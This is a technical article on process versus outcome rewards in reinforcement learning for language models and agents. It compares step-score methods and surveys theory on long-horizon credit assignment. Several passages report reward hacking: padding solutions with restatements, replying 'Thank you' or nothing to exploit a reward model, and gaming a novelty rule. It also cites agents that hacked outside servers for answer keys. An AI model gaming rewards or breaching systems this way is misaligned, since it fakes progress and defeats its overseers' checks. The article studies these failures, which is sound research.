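Under GRPO, outcome supervision assigns one advantage to the whole output. Step scores can make the advantage differ from line to line, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give them when they conflict with the outcome.

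### Four ways to use a step score

In the formulas below, R is the outcome reward, s₁ to sₙ are the step scores, and A is the advantage that GRPO computes from R alone. The credit cₖ is step k's score minus the average step score in the group, divided by the standard deviation. The developer sets λ, w and τ.

| Where the score enters | Formula |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward | reward = R + λ × (s₁ + … + sₙ) |
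| Advantage | advantage of step k = A + w × cₖ |
| Gate | advantage of step k = A if some attempts succeed and some fail, or cₖ if all fail |
| Selection of examples | train on an output only if R = 1 and every step scores at least τ |

Suppose two of four attempts at the pencil problem succeed, so GRPO gives each failed attempt an advantage of −1. One failed attempt contains the correct line "5 × 12 = 60", with a credit of +1, and the wrong line "60 − 18 = 48", with a credit of −1. Multiplying the credits by w = 0.3 and adding them to the advantage gives −0.7 and −1.3, so the update penalizes the mistake nearly twice as much as the correct line. With w = 2, the values are +1 and −3, so the update reinforces the correct line as strongly as GRPO reinforces a successful attempt. That is fine for a correct line, but a bad line mistakenly given a credit of +1 would be reinforced just as strongly.

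A gate leaves both lines at −1 because the outcomes already differ. If all four attempts fail, A is zero and the gate gives the two lines +1 and −1.

Under GRPO, adding the step scores to the outcome reward still gives every line the same advantage, so the training signal doesn't show which line is wrong. PPO, GRPO's predecessor, can apply each step score at the end of its step, so a token's advantage depends only on the scores from that token onward. With selection, the model learns to imitate the outputs that pass. A good evaluator would exclude the pencil solution whose two errors cancel, but the model learns nothing from excluded outputs.

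### Why adding up positive scores rewards padding

Suppose a model writes five useful steps and a process reward model (PRM) scores each at 0.8, for a total of 4.0. Adding five restatements scored at 0.7 each raises the total to 7.5, although the solution is no better. If the training reward is λ times this total, plus 1 for a right answer, then at λ = 1 the padded solution with a wrong answer gets 7.5 and the concise one with the right answer gets 5.0. With a smaller λ, a wrong solution needs more restatements to score higher, but it still can. At λ = 0.1, the concise right solution gets 1.4, and a wrong one exceeds that with 15 restatements.

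| Rule | Five steps | With five restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Sum of changes in value (from 0.5 to 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Padding lowers the mean here only because the restatements score below the other steps. If the five steps had scored 0.5 each, the same restatements would raise the mean to 0.6. Adding steps can never raise the minimum, but removing them can, so scoring by the minimum favours short outputs.

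The last row adds up advantages. The intermediate values cancel in this sum, so restatements that leave the chance of success at 0.9 earn nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that rewards of this kind, called potential-based shaping, leave the best policy unchanged. In a task that ends, this holds only if the final value is fixed, because otherwise the model could gain from an inflated last estimate.

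*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the padding problem in practice, where models repeated unnecessary steps to collect more reward. The paper proposes two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip caps step rewards so that most steps earn zero and only poor ones earn a negative reward. With a cap of 0.7, all ten steps above would earn zero. Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring step scores, which bounds the total much as rewarding changes in value does.

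### Training on the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum in a method called PURE. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels so that it tends to give wrong steps negative scores. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. The software approximates this by multiplying each score by a weight:

weight of step k = exp(−sₖ ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(−sⱼ ÷ T) over all steps j

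With T = 0.1, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. For a failed pencil solution, the two rules give these returns before the baseline is subtracted:

| Line | Step score | Sum of this and later scores | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| 60 − 18 = 48 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the last line for correct arithmetic even though it uses a wrong number. In a training example from Cheng and colleagues, the opening remarks scored well and the attempted solution scored badly, so summing taught the model to write the remarks and skip the solution. Training with sums collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5% before training.

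Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 updates. On one test, it reached the same accuracy as training with outcome rewards in about 30% as many updates. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests. The last column shows results for training in which a tenth of the problems also had known answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome rewards only | Step scores only | Step scores and some answers |
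|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Cheng and colleagues print an average of 49.3 for the second model with step scores only, but the five results they list average 48.3. The same model's average of 53.3 with both signals depends heavily on AMC23, a test of 40 problems. That version solved 33 of them, while the other two versions trained from the same base solved 24 each. On the remaining four tests, all three versions average between 45.3 and 46.0. The evidence for combining the two signals is more consistent for the other two starting models, where the combination leads by 2 to 4 points.

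Cheng and colleagues found that PURE still ended in reward hacking when the model was trained without any known answers. After about 270 updates, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its high scores for these openings could not account for the missing solution that should have followed. Using the minimum step score does not prevent this, because an output with almost no steps has few scores that could lower the minimum.

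Using known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed in another way. The model began to write long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers, and within five updates both accuracy and rewards had dropped. Giving zero reward to the repetitive solutions they could detect did not help much, because the model learned to produce kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

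### When every attempt fails

If every attempt in a group fails, outcome rewards provide no training signal for GRPO. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that this happened on 45.6% of MATH problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and still on 39.9% after one pass through the training data. On a harder collection, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

VeriGate applies the gate from the table above and uses the PRM only in these groups. For each step, it adds up the scores from that step to the end of the chain, then standardises the totals across the group. When a group contains both successful and failed attempts, the step scores have no effect, so they cannot override the outcome. However, the model learns nothing about individual steps from such mixed groups, and an answer that is correct by luck still earns full credit despite faulty reasoning.

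Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on MATH and tested them on six sets of math problems. They report average relative gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In these averages, one more correct answer out of 30 on AIME counts as a 50% gain. Compared with plain GRPO, average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one.

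The small model shows which part of the method matters most:

| Training signal | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, outcome only | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without adding later scores | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Adding the gate improves the product reward's results from disastrous to roughly level with Dr. GRPO. Scoring each step separately then adds about one point. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding a weighted outcome reward to every step score without a gate, but increasing the outcome's weight did not consistently improve results.

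To test for reward hacking, a second PRM that had played no part in training also scored the outputs. The model trained on the product averaged 0.51 under the training PRM and 0.03 under the second. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it exploited the training PRM less. However, both models' answers were correct less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so the better step scores did not lead to more correct answers.

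Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages do not change if every total in a group is shifted by the same amount or scaled by the same factor, but this does not rule out padding. Suppose two failed attempts share five steps scored 0.8 each, and one then adds five restatements scored 0.7 each. Under VeriGate's formula, the shared first step gets an advantage of +0.26 in the short attempt and +1.98 in the padded one. The short attempt's last step gets −1.31, while the first restatement in the padded attempt gets +0.02, so the update favours continuing over stopping. The gate confines this incentive to groups without a correct answer, and the small model's 512-token output limit also restrains it.

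### Scoring an agent's actions

An agent may take dozens of actions before it succeeds or fails, so it has more to gain from step scores than a model that writes four lines of arithmetic. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their method is called Principle Process Reward. An 8-billion-parameter judge picks the relevant criteria for each search from a fixed list, such as correctness and relevance, and gives a score between 0 and 1. The reward for a step is

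reward for step k = sₖ + R − 1

where R is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A search scored at 0.8 earns +0.8 in a successful run and −0.2 in a failed one. No step in a failed run can earn a positive reward, however good it looks, and no step in a successful run can earn a negative one.

The formula removes the reward for padding in failed runs, where each extra step scored at 0.7 lowers the sum of step rewards by 0.3. In successful runs R − 1 is zero, so five restatements still raise the sum from 4.0 to 7.5. The agent did not exploit this in the experiments. It searched more at first and then settled at one search per question.

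Averaged over seven question sets, the 3-billion-parameter agent trained with step scores answered 37.5% of questions with an exact match, compared with 32.7% for the best agent trained on outcomes alone. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 40.0% and 38.1%. When three other evaluators supplied poorer step scores, the larger agent scored 32.6% to 34.9%, below every method that used outcomes alone.

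How the scores entered the reward also mattered. On three of the question sets, the smaller agent averaged 49.1% with the formula above, 44.6% when Xu and colleagues added the step scores to the final reward, and 38.4% when they used the raw scores at each step. Their judge was not very accurate. It scored 61.3% on a test of search steps, compared with 59.0% for the model they started from. Part of its advantage seems to be that it almost always gave a valid score, while two of the other judges often failed to follow the required format.

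*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind TIPS, introduces DM-PRM, a method that does not require training an evaluator. It uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, to estimate the probability that each action made progress. DM-PRM standardises these probabilities and adds them to the advantage, as in the second row of the first table.

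The agent was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using objects, and bought products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Fan and colleagues added DM-PRM to GRPO and to two other methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already give credit to single actions by comparing attempts that pass through the same situations. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

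| Training method | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

The gain is largest for GRPO, which has no other way to tell actions apart. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of the 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of the 16 WebShop groups, but DM-PRM still provided a signal in those groups. With GiGPO, however, success on two-object ALFWorld tasks fell from 81.1% to 67.8%.

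DM-PRM credits an action only for its own score, not for the scores that follow. If the ten steps in the padding example made up the whole group, the useful steps would get +0.5 and the restatements −0.5. (The standard deviation is 0.05, but DM-PRM divides by at least 0.1.) Padding therefore gets negative credit as long as it scores below the group's average.

Comparing every action's score with one average can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In WebShop, an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong products, so purchases score low and searches score high. With a single average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of its kind, such as one purchase with other purchases. They used the outcome reward to train the choice between kinds.

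They also replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid action with a new effect and 0 to all others. The agent learned to satisfy the rule by looking around and checking its inventory, which did not advance the task. After 60 rounds it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is very large.

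DM-PRM does not strictly prevent step scores from overriding the outcome. The two signals are on the same scale, and the step scores are multiplied by a weight w, which was 1 for ALFWorld and 0.3 for WebShop. At w = 1, an action that scores two standard deviations below average loses probability even in a run with an advantage of +1. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the added term is not potential-based shaping and can change what the model ends up learning. The decision model is given the run's outcome before it scores the actions, which ties its scores loosely to that outcome. On ALFWorld, however, the kind of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did.

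### DeepSeek-R1's case against PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons, but adds that this does not show PRMs cannot work. The first reason is that general reasoning has no clear division into small steps. This is no longer much of an obstacle for agents, since each action is a natural step, but it remains a problem for written reasoning. VeriGate still splits solutions at blank lines, and Agrawal and colleagues list poor splitting as a limitation.

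The second reason is that step correctness is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Later work has largely solved this problem for mathematics, where TIPS trained a strong evaluator from verdicts on whole solutions. DM-PRM also needed no step labels in its two environments. Judging steps is still difficult elsewhere. For example, Xu and colleagues' judge scored only 61.3% on search steps.

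The third is that a model trained against a PRM will inevitably exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process. PURE's results with step scores alone support the claim about exploitation. Known answers, gates and outcome-dependent rewards reduced the problem enough for useful training without retraining the evaluator, but they all need a reliable check of the outcome, which the bus report lacks. DeepSeek had the same problem with writing and other tasks that lack a reliable reward, and limited reinforcement learning on them to a few hundred updates. Rewarding how reasoning looks can also make it less informative about what the model is doing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts fabricated reasoning as a form of reward hacking.

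*DeepSeek-R1* also concludes that the benefits of a PRM were small compared with the extra computation it required in large-scale training. The newer results weaken this objection, since scoring took under 2% of DM-PRM's training time and cost less than $20 per run. But they don't settle it, because none of these experiments trained a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

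### When the model checks its own steps

A developer could avoid using a separate evaluator by having the model score its own steps as it trains. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its experiments used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already learned from worked examples, on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks, either separately or together. Each resulting model then judged whether its own answers were correct, once from the final answer alone and once with the full reasoning.

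| Training | Judging from the answer | Judging from the full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Agent tasks | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Five separate models, weights merged | 80.6 | 82.3 |

Training on all five kinds of task together raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 56.0% to 81.2%, but the model became much worse at judging from its full reasoning. The largest drop was in instruction following, from 72.3 to 27.5. In these tasks, the reasoning often states a correct plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and the judge approves the response even if the answer breaks the rule.

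Models that performed better on the task tended to be worse at judging their answers from the full reasoning (a correlation of −0.53) and better at judging them from the answer alone (+0.63). If these correlations cover only the nine models tested, neither is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires about 0.67. Each model also judged its own answers, so the tests differed in difficulty. The fall from 83.3 to 58.1 is stronger evidence than these correlations.

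Agent training had the opposite effect. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that an agent has to keep checking the results of its actions, and that this carries over to checking written reasoning. Training for success therefore need not weaken a model's ability to verify. But a developer who uses the model as its own step evaluator would need to test its judgement throughout training, or have a fixed earlier version do the scoring.

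## When does a long task need scores before its end?

When a task is as short and easy to check as the pencil problem, GRPO can train a model by scoring only its final answers. Many tasks that developers now give to agents are far longer. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, an agent makes about 318 tool calls per task, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). The best agent finished 20.6% of the tasks. A pass-or-fail reward would give every unfinished task the same score, whether the agent made no progress or only missed a final check.

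*OSWorld 2.0* therefore gives partial credit for about 27 checkpoints per task, and by that measure the best agent scored 54.8%. But it applies all the checkpoints to the final state of the computer, so this is still outcome supervision, though finer-grained, and it doesn't show which of the 318 calls helped.

According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, final rewards become sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. How much this matters depends on the assumptions. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from final rewards takes only polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, so doubling a task's length multiplies the data by a fixed factor. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) proves that, under other conditions, the data needed to judge an early step grow exponentially with its distance from the end.

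### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues start with a set of finished attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. They assume that this total is the sum of hidden step rewards. Their method has three stages:

1. On half of the attempts, fit a step-reward function whose sums come as close as possible to the recorded totals.
2. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half.
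3. Train on that second half with any method that needs step rewards.

The theorem limits the error that the fitted function introduces. For a task of H steps, n attempts and a total reward between 0 and 1,

error in a policy's estimated reward ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(K ÷ δ) ÷ n)

Here K is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails, and C measures how well the data cover what the policy does. To keep the same guarantee, n has to grow in proportion to H³, so a task twice as long needs eight times as many attempts.

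C is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contain that combination. Suppose a task consists of 40 choices between left and right, the data come from coin flips, and the policy always goes left. If the situation at each choice is the same however the agent got there, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 at every step, so C is 2. Earlier analyses often compared whole routes, which here gives a ratio of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Jia and colleagues show that the much smaller step-level ratio is enough.

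Errors in the fitted step rewards can cancel. The fitted function might overrate one step by 0.2 and underrate the next by 0.2. Its totals would then be correct in the data but wrong for a policy that takes only one of those steps. The proof rules this out for situations that occur often. Suppose attempts reach the same situation by two routes, one overrated by 0.2 and the other underrated by 0.2. The same continuations follow both routes, and no continuation can cancel both errors, so some fitted totals will not match the data.

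*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that the number of attempts needed to learn from whole-attempt scores depends heavily on whether rewards add up across steps. If they do, and each step can earn up to 1, the number needed in the worst case grows with H⁴, where H is the number of steps. That is one factor of H more than with a score for each step. If the reward is 1 only when every step succeeds, any method may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with good coverage. For example, suppose a task has 20 two-way choices, each with one right option, and the data comes from choosing by coin flip. When rewards add up, an attempt with 13 right choices earns 13, and comparing many attempts shows what each choice contributes. When every choice has to be right, only about one attempt in a million earns anything, and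 the rest get zero however many choices were right.

Even a short task can be hard to learn from a final score alone. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data by trial and error. The paper also gives a polynomial guarantee, but it constructs a two-step problem that is easy with step rewards and hard without them. With only a final reward, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward.

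### How far back a final result reaches

Emadi starts from factory inspection, where a chip fails its last test and any of a hundred production stages may be at fault. Emadi models a chain by its state after each step, such as "on track" or "in error", and then asks how many final results are needed to tell whether a given early step was sound.

Two numbers decide this. The signal strength D measures how much the likely states right after a sound step differ from those right after a faulty one. (It is a chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart.) The other number, c, is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. After m more steps, at most D × c^m is left, and telling the two cases apart takes at least roughly 1 ÷ (D × c^m) results. Solving for m gives the farthest step that n results can judge:

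reach = ln(nD) ÷ ln(1/c)

With n = 10,000 and D = 0.2, nD is 2,000 and its natural logarithm is 7.60. At c = 0.85 the reach is 7.60 ÷ 0.163, or about 47 steps, and at c = 0.90 it is 7.60 ÷ 0.105, or about 72 steps.

| c | Reach with 10,000 results | Results needed to judge a step 100 steps before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 47 steps | 57 million |
| 0.90 | 72 steps | 190,000 |
| 0.95 | 148 steps | 840 |
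| 0.99 | 756 steps | 14 |

All of these are best cases, since a step within reach may still be hard to judge. In one of Emadi's simulations, the formula gave a reach of 26 steps, but a simple test was already no better than guessing after about 23 steps.

Suppose first that an agent never recovers from an error. Then c is the share of steps it gets right, and the reach is the number of steps at which its success rate falls to 1 in 2,000. A 47-step chain at c = 0.85 succeeds about five times in 10,000 attempts, so its results provide little information. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a reach of hundreds of steps.

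Now suppose that errors can be repaired, and each step has a 4% chance of switching the chain from sound to faulty or back. Here c is again about 0.85, but an early error lowers the chance of success 47 steps later by only about 2 percentage points. The final result is therefore weak evidence about whether the early step was sound. Such small effects can still add up over a long task, and a false price in the bus report matters to someone who reads it for the prices, even if it doesn't change the recommendation.

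### More attempts or more checkpoints

One response to a fading signal is to run more attempts from the same starting point, as GRPO does. The reach grows only with the logarithm of n, so sixteen times as many independent results extend it by 26 steps at c = 0.90 and by 17 at c = 0.85.

Emadi argues that the gain is even smaller because attempts from one starting point tend to succeed or fail together. The formula is the same as for the effective number of votes on a panel, with its ceiling of 1/r. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's attempts at the same problem and found that 16 attempts were worth 2.2 independent ones. This probably overstates the difficulty for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem, because much of that correlation must come from some problems being easier than others. Separately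 sampled attempts at a given problem are independent, so 16 attempts count as 16 when estimating the success rate on that problem. The logarithm still limits the gain either way.

The alternative is a checkpoint, a score partway through that shows whether the work is still on track. The signal from a step then only has to last until the next checkpoint. If c is the same throughout, even spacing is best, because the longest gap determines how many attempts the hardest step needs. In a simulated 20-step chain with three checkpoints, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three uneven schedules. If some stages lose the signal faster, Emadi proves that placing each checkpoint as far along as the data allow requires the fewest checkpoints. This puts them closer together in those stages.

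Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to research and write the bus report, with c = 0.90 and D = 0.2:

| Checkpoints before the end | Longest gap | Attempts needed, at least | Scores needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 270 trillion | 270 trillion |
| 4 | 60 | 2,800 | 14,000 |
| 9 | 30 | 118 | 1,180 |
| 29 | 10 | 15 | 450 |
| 299 | 1 | 6 | 1,800 |

If every score takes the same amount of work, total scoring work is lowest when checkpoints are about 1 ÷ ln(1/c) steps apart, which is 9 or 10 steps here. Scoring every step takes four times as much work. Including the work of running the agent would favour closer spacing. The table also assumes each checkpoint is accurate. With real evaluators, scoring every step produces more false alarms, and the error of a combined PRM score can grow with the number of steps.

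Emadi warns against adding up checkpoint scores to get a reward when every step has to be right. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step chain has 99 correct steps on average, but the whole chain is right only 37% of the time. Rewarding only flawless chains, however, can make the training signal very weak. At 95% accuracy per step over 100 steps, the factor that scales the signal is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.006. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the stricter reward as the model improves.

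The second GSM8K experiment is meant to show the danger of summing step scores. Among 50 solutions, eight had at least 80% of their steps marked correct but ended in a wrong answer. In six of those eight, the automatic check passed every step, because it tested whether the numbers were consistent and could not detect a misread problem. Multiplying the step scores would also have given these six full marks. They are evidence of a weak checker, and only the other two are relevant to how scores should be combined.

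### Which assumptions fit a language model?

The two results differ first in what counts as the same situation. Jia and colleagues' result requires different attempts to pass through the same situations. If the situation is the entire text so far, as in the usual token-by-token description of a language model, two attempts that have diverged never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage number then becomes the ratio for whole routes, which was a trillion in the example with 40 choices. Emadi defines the chain's states by their meaning, so "x = 5" and "x equals 5" count as the same state.

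The second difference is whether rewards add up, which again depends on the choice of state. A chain that succeeds only if every step is right fits the additive form if the state records whether an error has occurred and the whole reward comes at the last step. But this makes coverage worse. If errors can't be corrected, a perfect policy always reaches the end without one, while the model that produced the data does so only as often as it succeeds, so C is at least 1 divided by that model's success rate. For a 100-step task, this lower bound is 2.7 if the model gets 99% of its steps right, 169 at 95%, and 11 million at 85%.

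So in both analyses, whether a task with fatal errors needs scores before its end depends on how often the model already succeeds. This agrees with R1-Zero's success in learning from final answers, since the model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before training.

Neither set of assumptions describes language models well. Exact texts almost never repeat, but a network can learn to treat texts with the same meaning alike, and neither theorem measures how well it does so. Assuming that errors are fatal is realistic for a formal proof but less so for ordinary reasoning, where a chain can recover from a wrong step. Nobody seems to have measured c for real reasoning chains. Emadi's tests of the decay rate used artificial chains with a chosen c, and the GSM8K experiments tested other claims.

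Emadi's limit is also based only on the information in final results. A learner that recognises intermediate states can do better by working backwards. It first learns which late states lead to success, then treats reaching one of them as the goal for earlier steps. An experiment with search agents shows how this might work.

### Search agents that learn which facts matter

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) introduces FactAgent, which answers questions in at most eight rounds. In each round it searches, writes short facts from the results into a store, or answers. Attempts at the same question rarely contain the same text, but they often find the same facts, even if worded differently. Grouping equivalent facts gives the attempts something in common, much as Jia and colleagues require.

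The method estimates how useful each fact is from the outcomes in a GRPO group:

usefulness = (successes with the fact + 0.5) ÷ (attempts with the fact + 1) − success rate of the group

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. One fact appears in four attempts, three of them successful, so its usefulness is 3.5 ÷ 5 − 0.5 = +0.20. The first time an attempt stores this fact, it earns a reward of about 0.20, and a fifth of that goes to the search that found the fact. Storing it again earns nothing, which removes the incentive to pad with repeats. The training method adds half of each reward to the ordinary outcome advantage.

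The method uses no outside evaluator, so all the information still comes from final answers. However, the formula has an odd effect when all attempts in a group have the same outcome. If every attempt fails, a fact found once gets 0.5 ÷ 2 − 0 = +0.25, and if every attempt succeeds, it gets −0.25. On hard questions, the agent is therefore rewarded for storing almost any new fact, even an irrelevant one.

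The tests used three sets of single-hop questions, which need one piece of evidence, and four sets of multi-hop questions, which need several. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the 7-billion-parameter agent.

| Training | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.5 | 45.8 |
| Only identical facts grouped | 52.4 | 44.4 |
| No credit passed back to searches | 50.6 | 38.7 |
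| Final reward only | 47.5 | 31.4 |

Removing the step rewards lowers FactAgent's score by 8.0 points on single-hop questions and 14.4 on multi-hop ones, as one would expect if longer tasks need step rewards more. But FactAgent trained only on final rewards is a weak comparison. It averaged 40.5 over all seven sets, below the 43.2 of Search-R1, an ordinary search agent also trained only on final rewards. FactAgent has to learn an unfamiliar routine of storing facts, and it hardly learns this from the final reward alone. The share of relevant facts in its store rose by nearly 40% with step rewards but showed no clear rise without them. ReSearch, another agent trained only on final rewards, averaged 48.0, against 51.2 for FactAgent with step rewards, and did better than FactAgent on one of the multi-hop sets. However, ReSearch could search Google, while FactAgent had a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

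Eight rounds are also far fewer than the 47 or 72 steps in Emadi's examples. Step scores can evidently help on tasks much shorter than those where the final result is no longer useful for judging the first step. DM-PRM's gains on household and shopping tasks also suggest this.

### Subgoals in computer use

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tested much longer runs. They divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which an agent has to complete in order. For recorded runs, people labelled which subgoal each action served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the action advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored new runs from 14 models, including these six:

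| Agent | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.8% | 92.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% |

The agents rank differently in the two columns. Opus 4.8 finished more tasks than Terra, but Terra got further when it failed. If tasks have similar numbers of subgoals, a failed Terra run missed about a quarter of them and a failed Opus 4.8 run about 60%. A pass-or-fail reward gives both runs zero. The judge is itself a GPT-5.6 model, so it may favor GPT-5.6 agents. Wang and colleagues note that it ranked four other models above itself on finished tasks, but on subgoals the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places.

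These figures allow a rough test of the idea that errors are fatal. Suppose every task has nine subgoals, each equally likely to succeed, and the first failure ends the run. To finish 28.9% of tasks, M3 must succeed at each subgoal it attempts 87% of the time. It would then complete 53% of all subgoals, close to the measured 52.5%. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 86%, and the measured share is 85.6%. For Sol, it gives 85%, but the measured share is 93.1%, so Sol may fail later in its runs or carry on after a missed subgoal.

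With c = 0.87 per subgoal and D = 0.2, 10,000 final results would reach back 55 subgoals, far more than nine, while a single GRPO group of sixteen runs would reach back only about eight. By this estimate, final rewards could still train M3 on such tasks if it had many runs to learn from, and subgoal scores would mainly reduce the number of runs needed. But Qwen 3.6 27B, a weaker agent, finished none of the 79 tasks that used unfamiliar versions of Linux, so it would have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward on those tasks.

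Subgoals also seem to be about the right interval at which to have a judge score a run. Sol agreed with the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement of a second person. It was much less reliable on single actions. Its F1 score for judging whether an action made progress was 74.7, compared with 94.1 for people. Judging a whole run cost about 82 cents with Sol and 5 cents with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which was right on 91.2% of subgoals.

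Even subgoal scores miss some faults that the action labels reveal. Opus 5 once spent 59 actions on something irrelevant and still completed every subgoal. M3 needed 21 actions for each subgoal it completed, while Sol needed 5. Wang and colleagues also worry about agents that reach the right end state by unacceptable means, and cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into outside servers to get answer keys. They have not yet trained an agent on their subgoal scores, so it is unknown whether this would improve the agent or teach it to produce work that the judge mistakes for a finished subgoal.

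### Short and long tasks compared

A developer choosing between final rewards and step scores should consider the model's current success rate first, then the length of the task. A model that completes a 300-step task half the time can learn a lot from final rewards, but one that almost never solves a short problem needs some other signal. Length matters because models fail more often on long tasks, and each failure has more steps that could have caused it.

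| | Short task with a checkable answer | Task of hundreds of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Type of reward | A rule-based check of the final answer | A check of the end state where one exists, with scores for subgoals |
| Spacing of scores | One at the end, with step scores if every attempt in a group fails | At natural subgoals, closer together where work often goes wrong |
| Cost | Almost nothing per attempt | In *OSWorld-Pro*, 5 to 82 cents to judge a run, and $0.15 to $9.56 to produce it |
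| Main risk | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer | With a final reward only, too few successes to learn from; with subgoal scores, an agent that learns to satisfy the judge |

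## Why does one evaluator's overall score fail on a long report?

An agent that operates a computer leaves behind an end state, which code or a judge can inspect. The bus report leaves only forty paragraphs of text, so the easiest reward to set up is one judge's overall mark. Such a mark can fail for five reasons:

- A false statement in one paragraph hardly changes the judge's impression of the whole.
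- Fluent, well-organised text passes for an answer.
- The judge has not seen the sources.
- The judge does not know the subject.
- The judge gives most reports nearly the same score, so training has little to compare.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix another. For example, a judge that has read every source can still give every report the same score of 85.

### How often judges agree with experts

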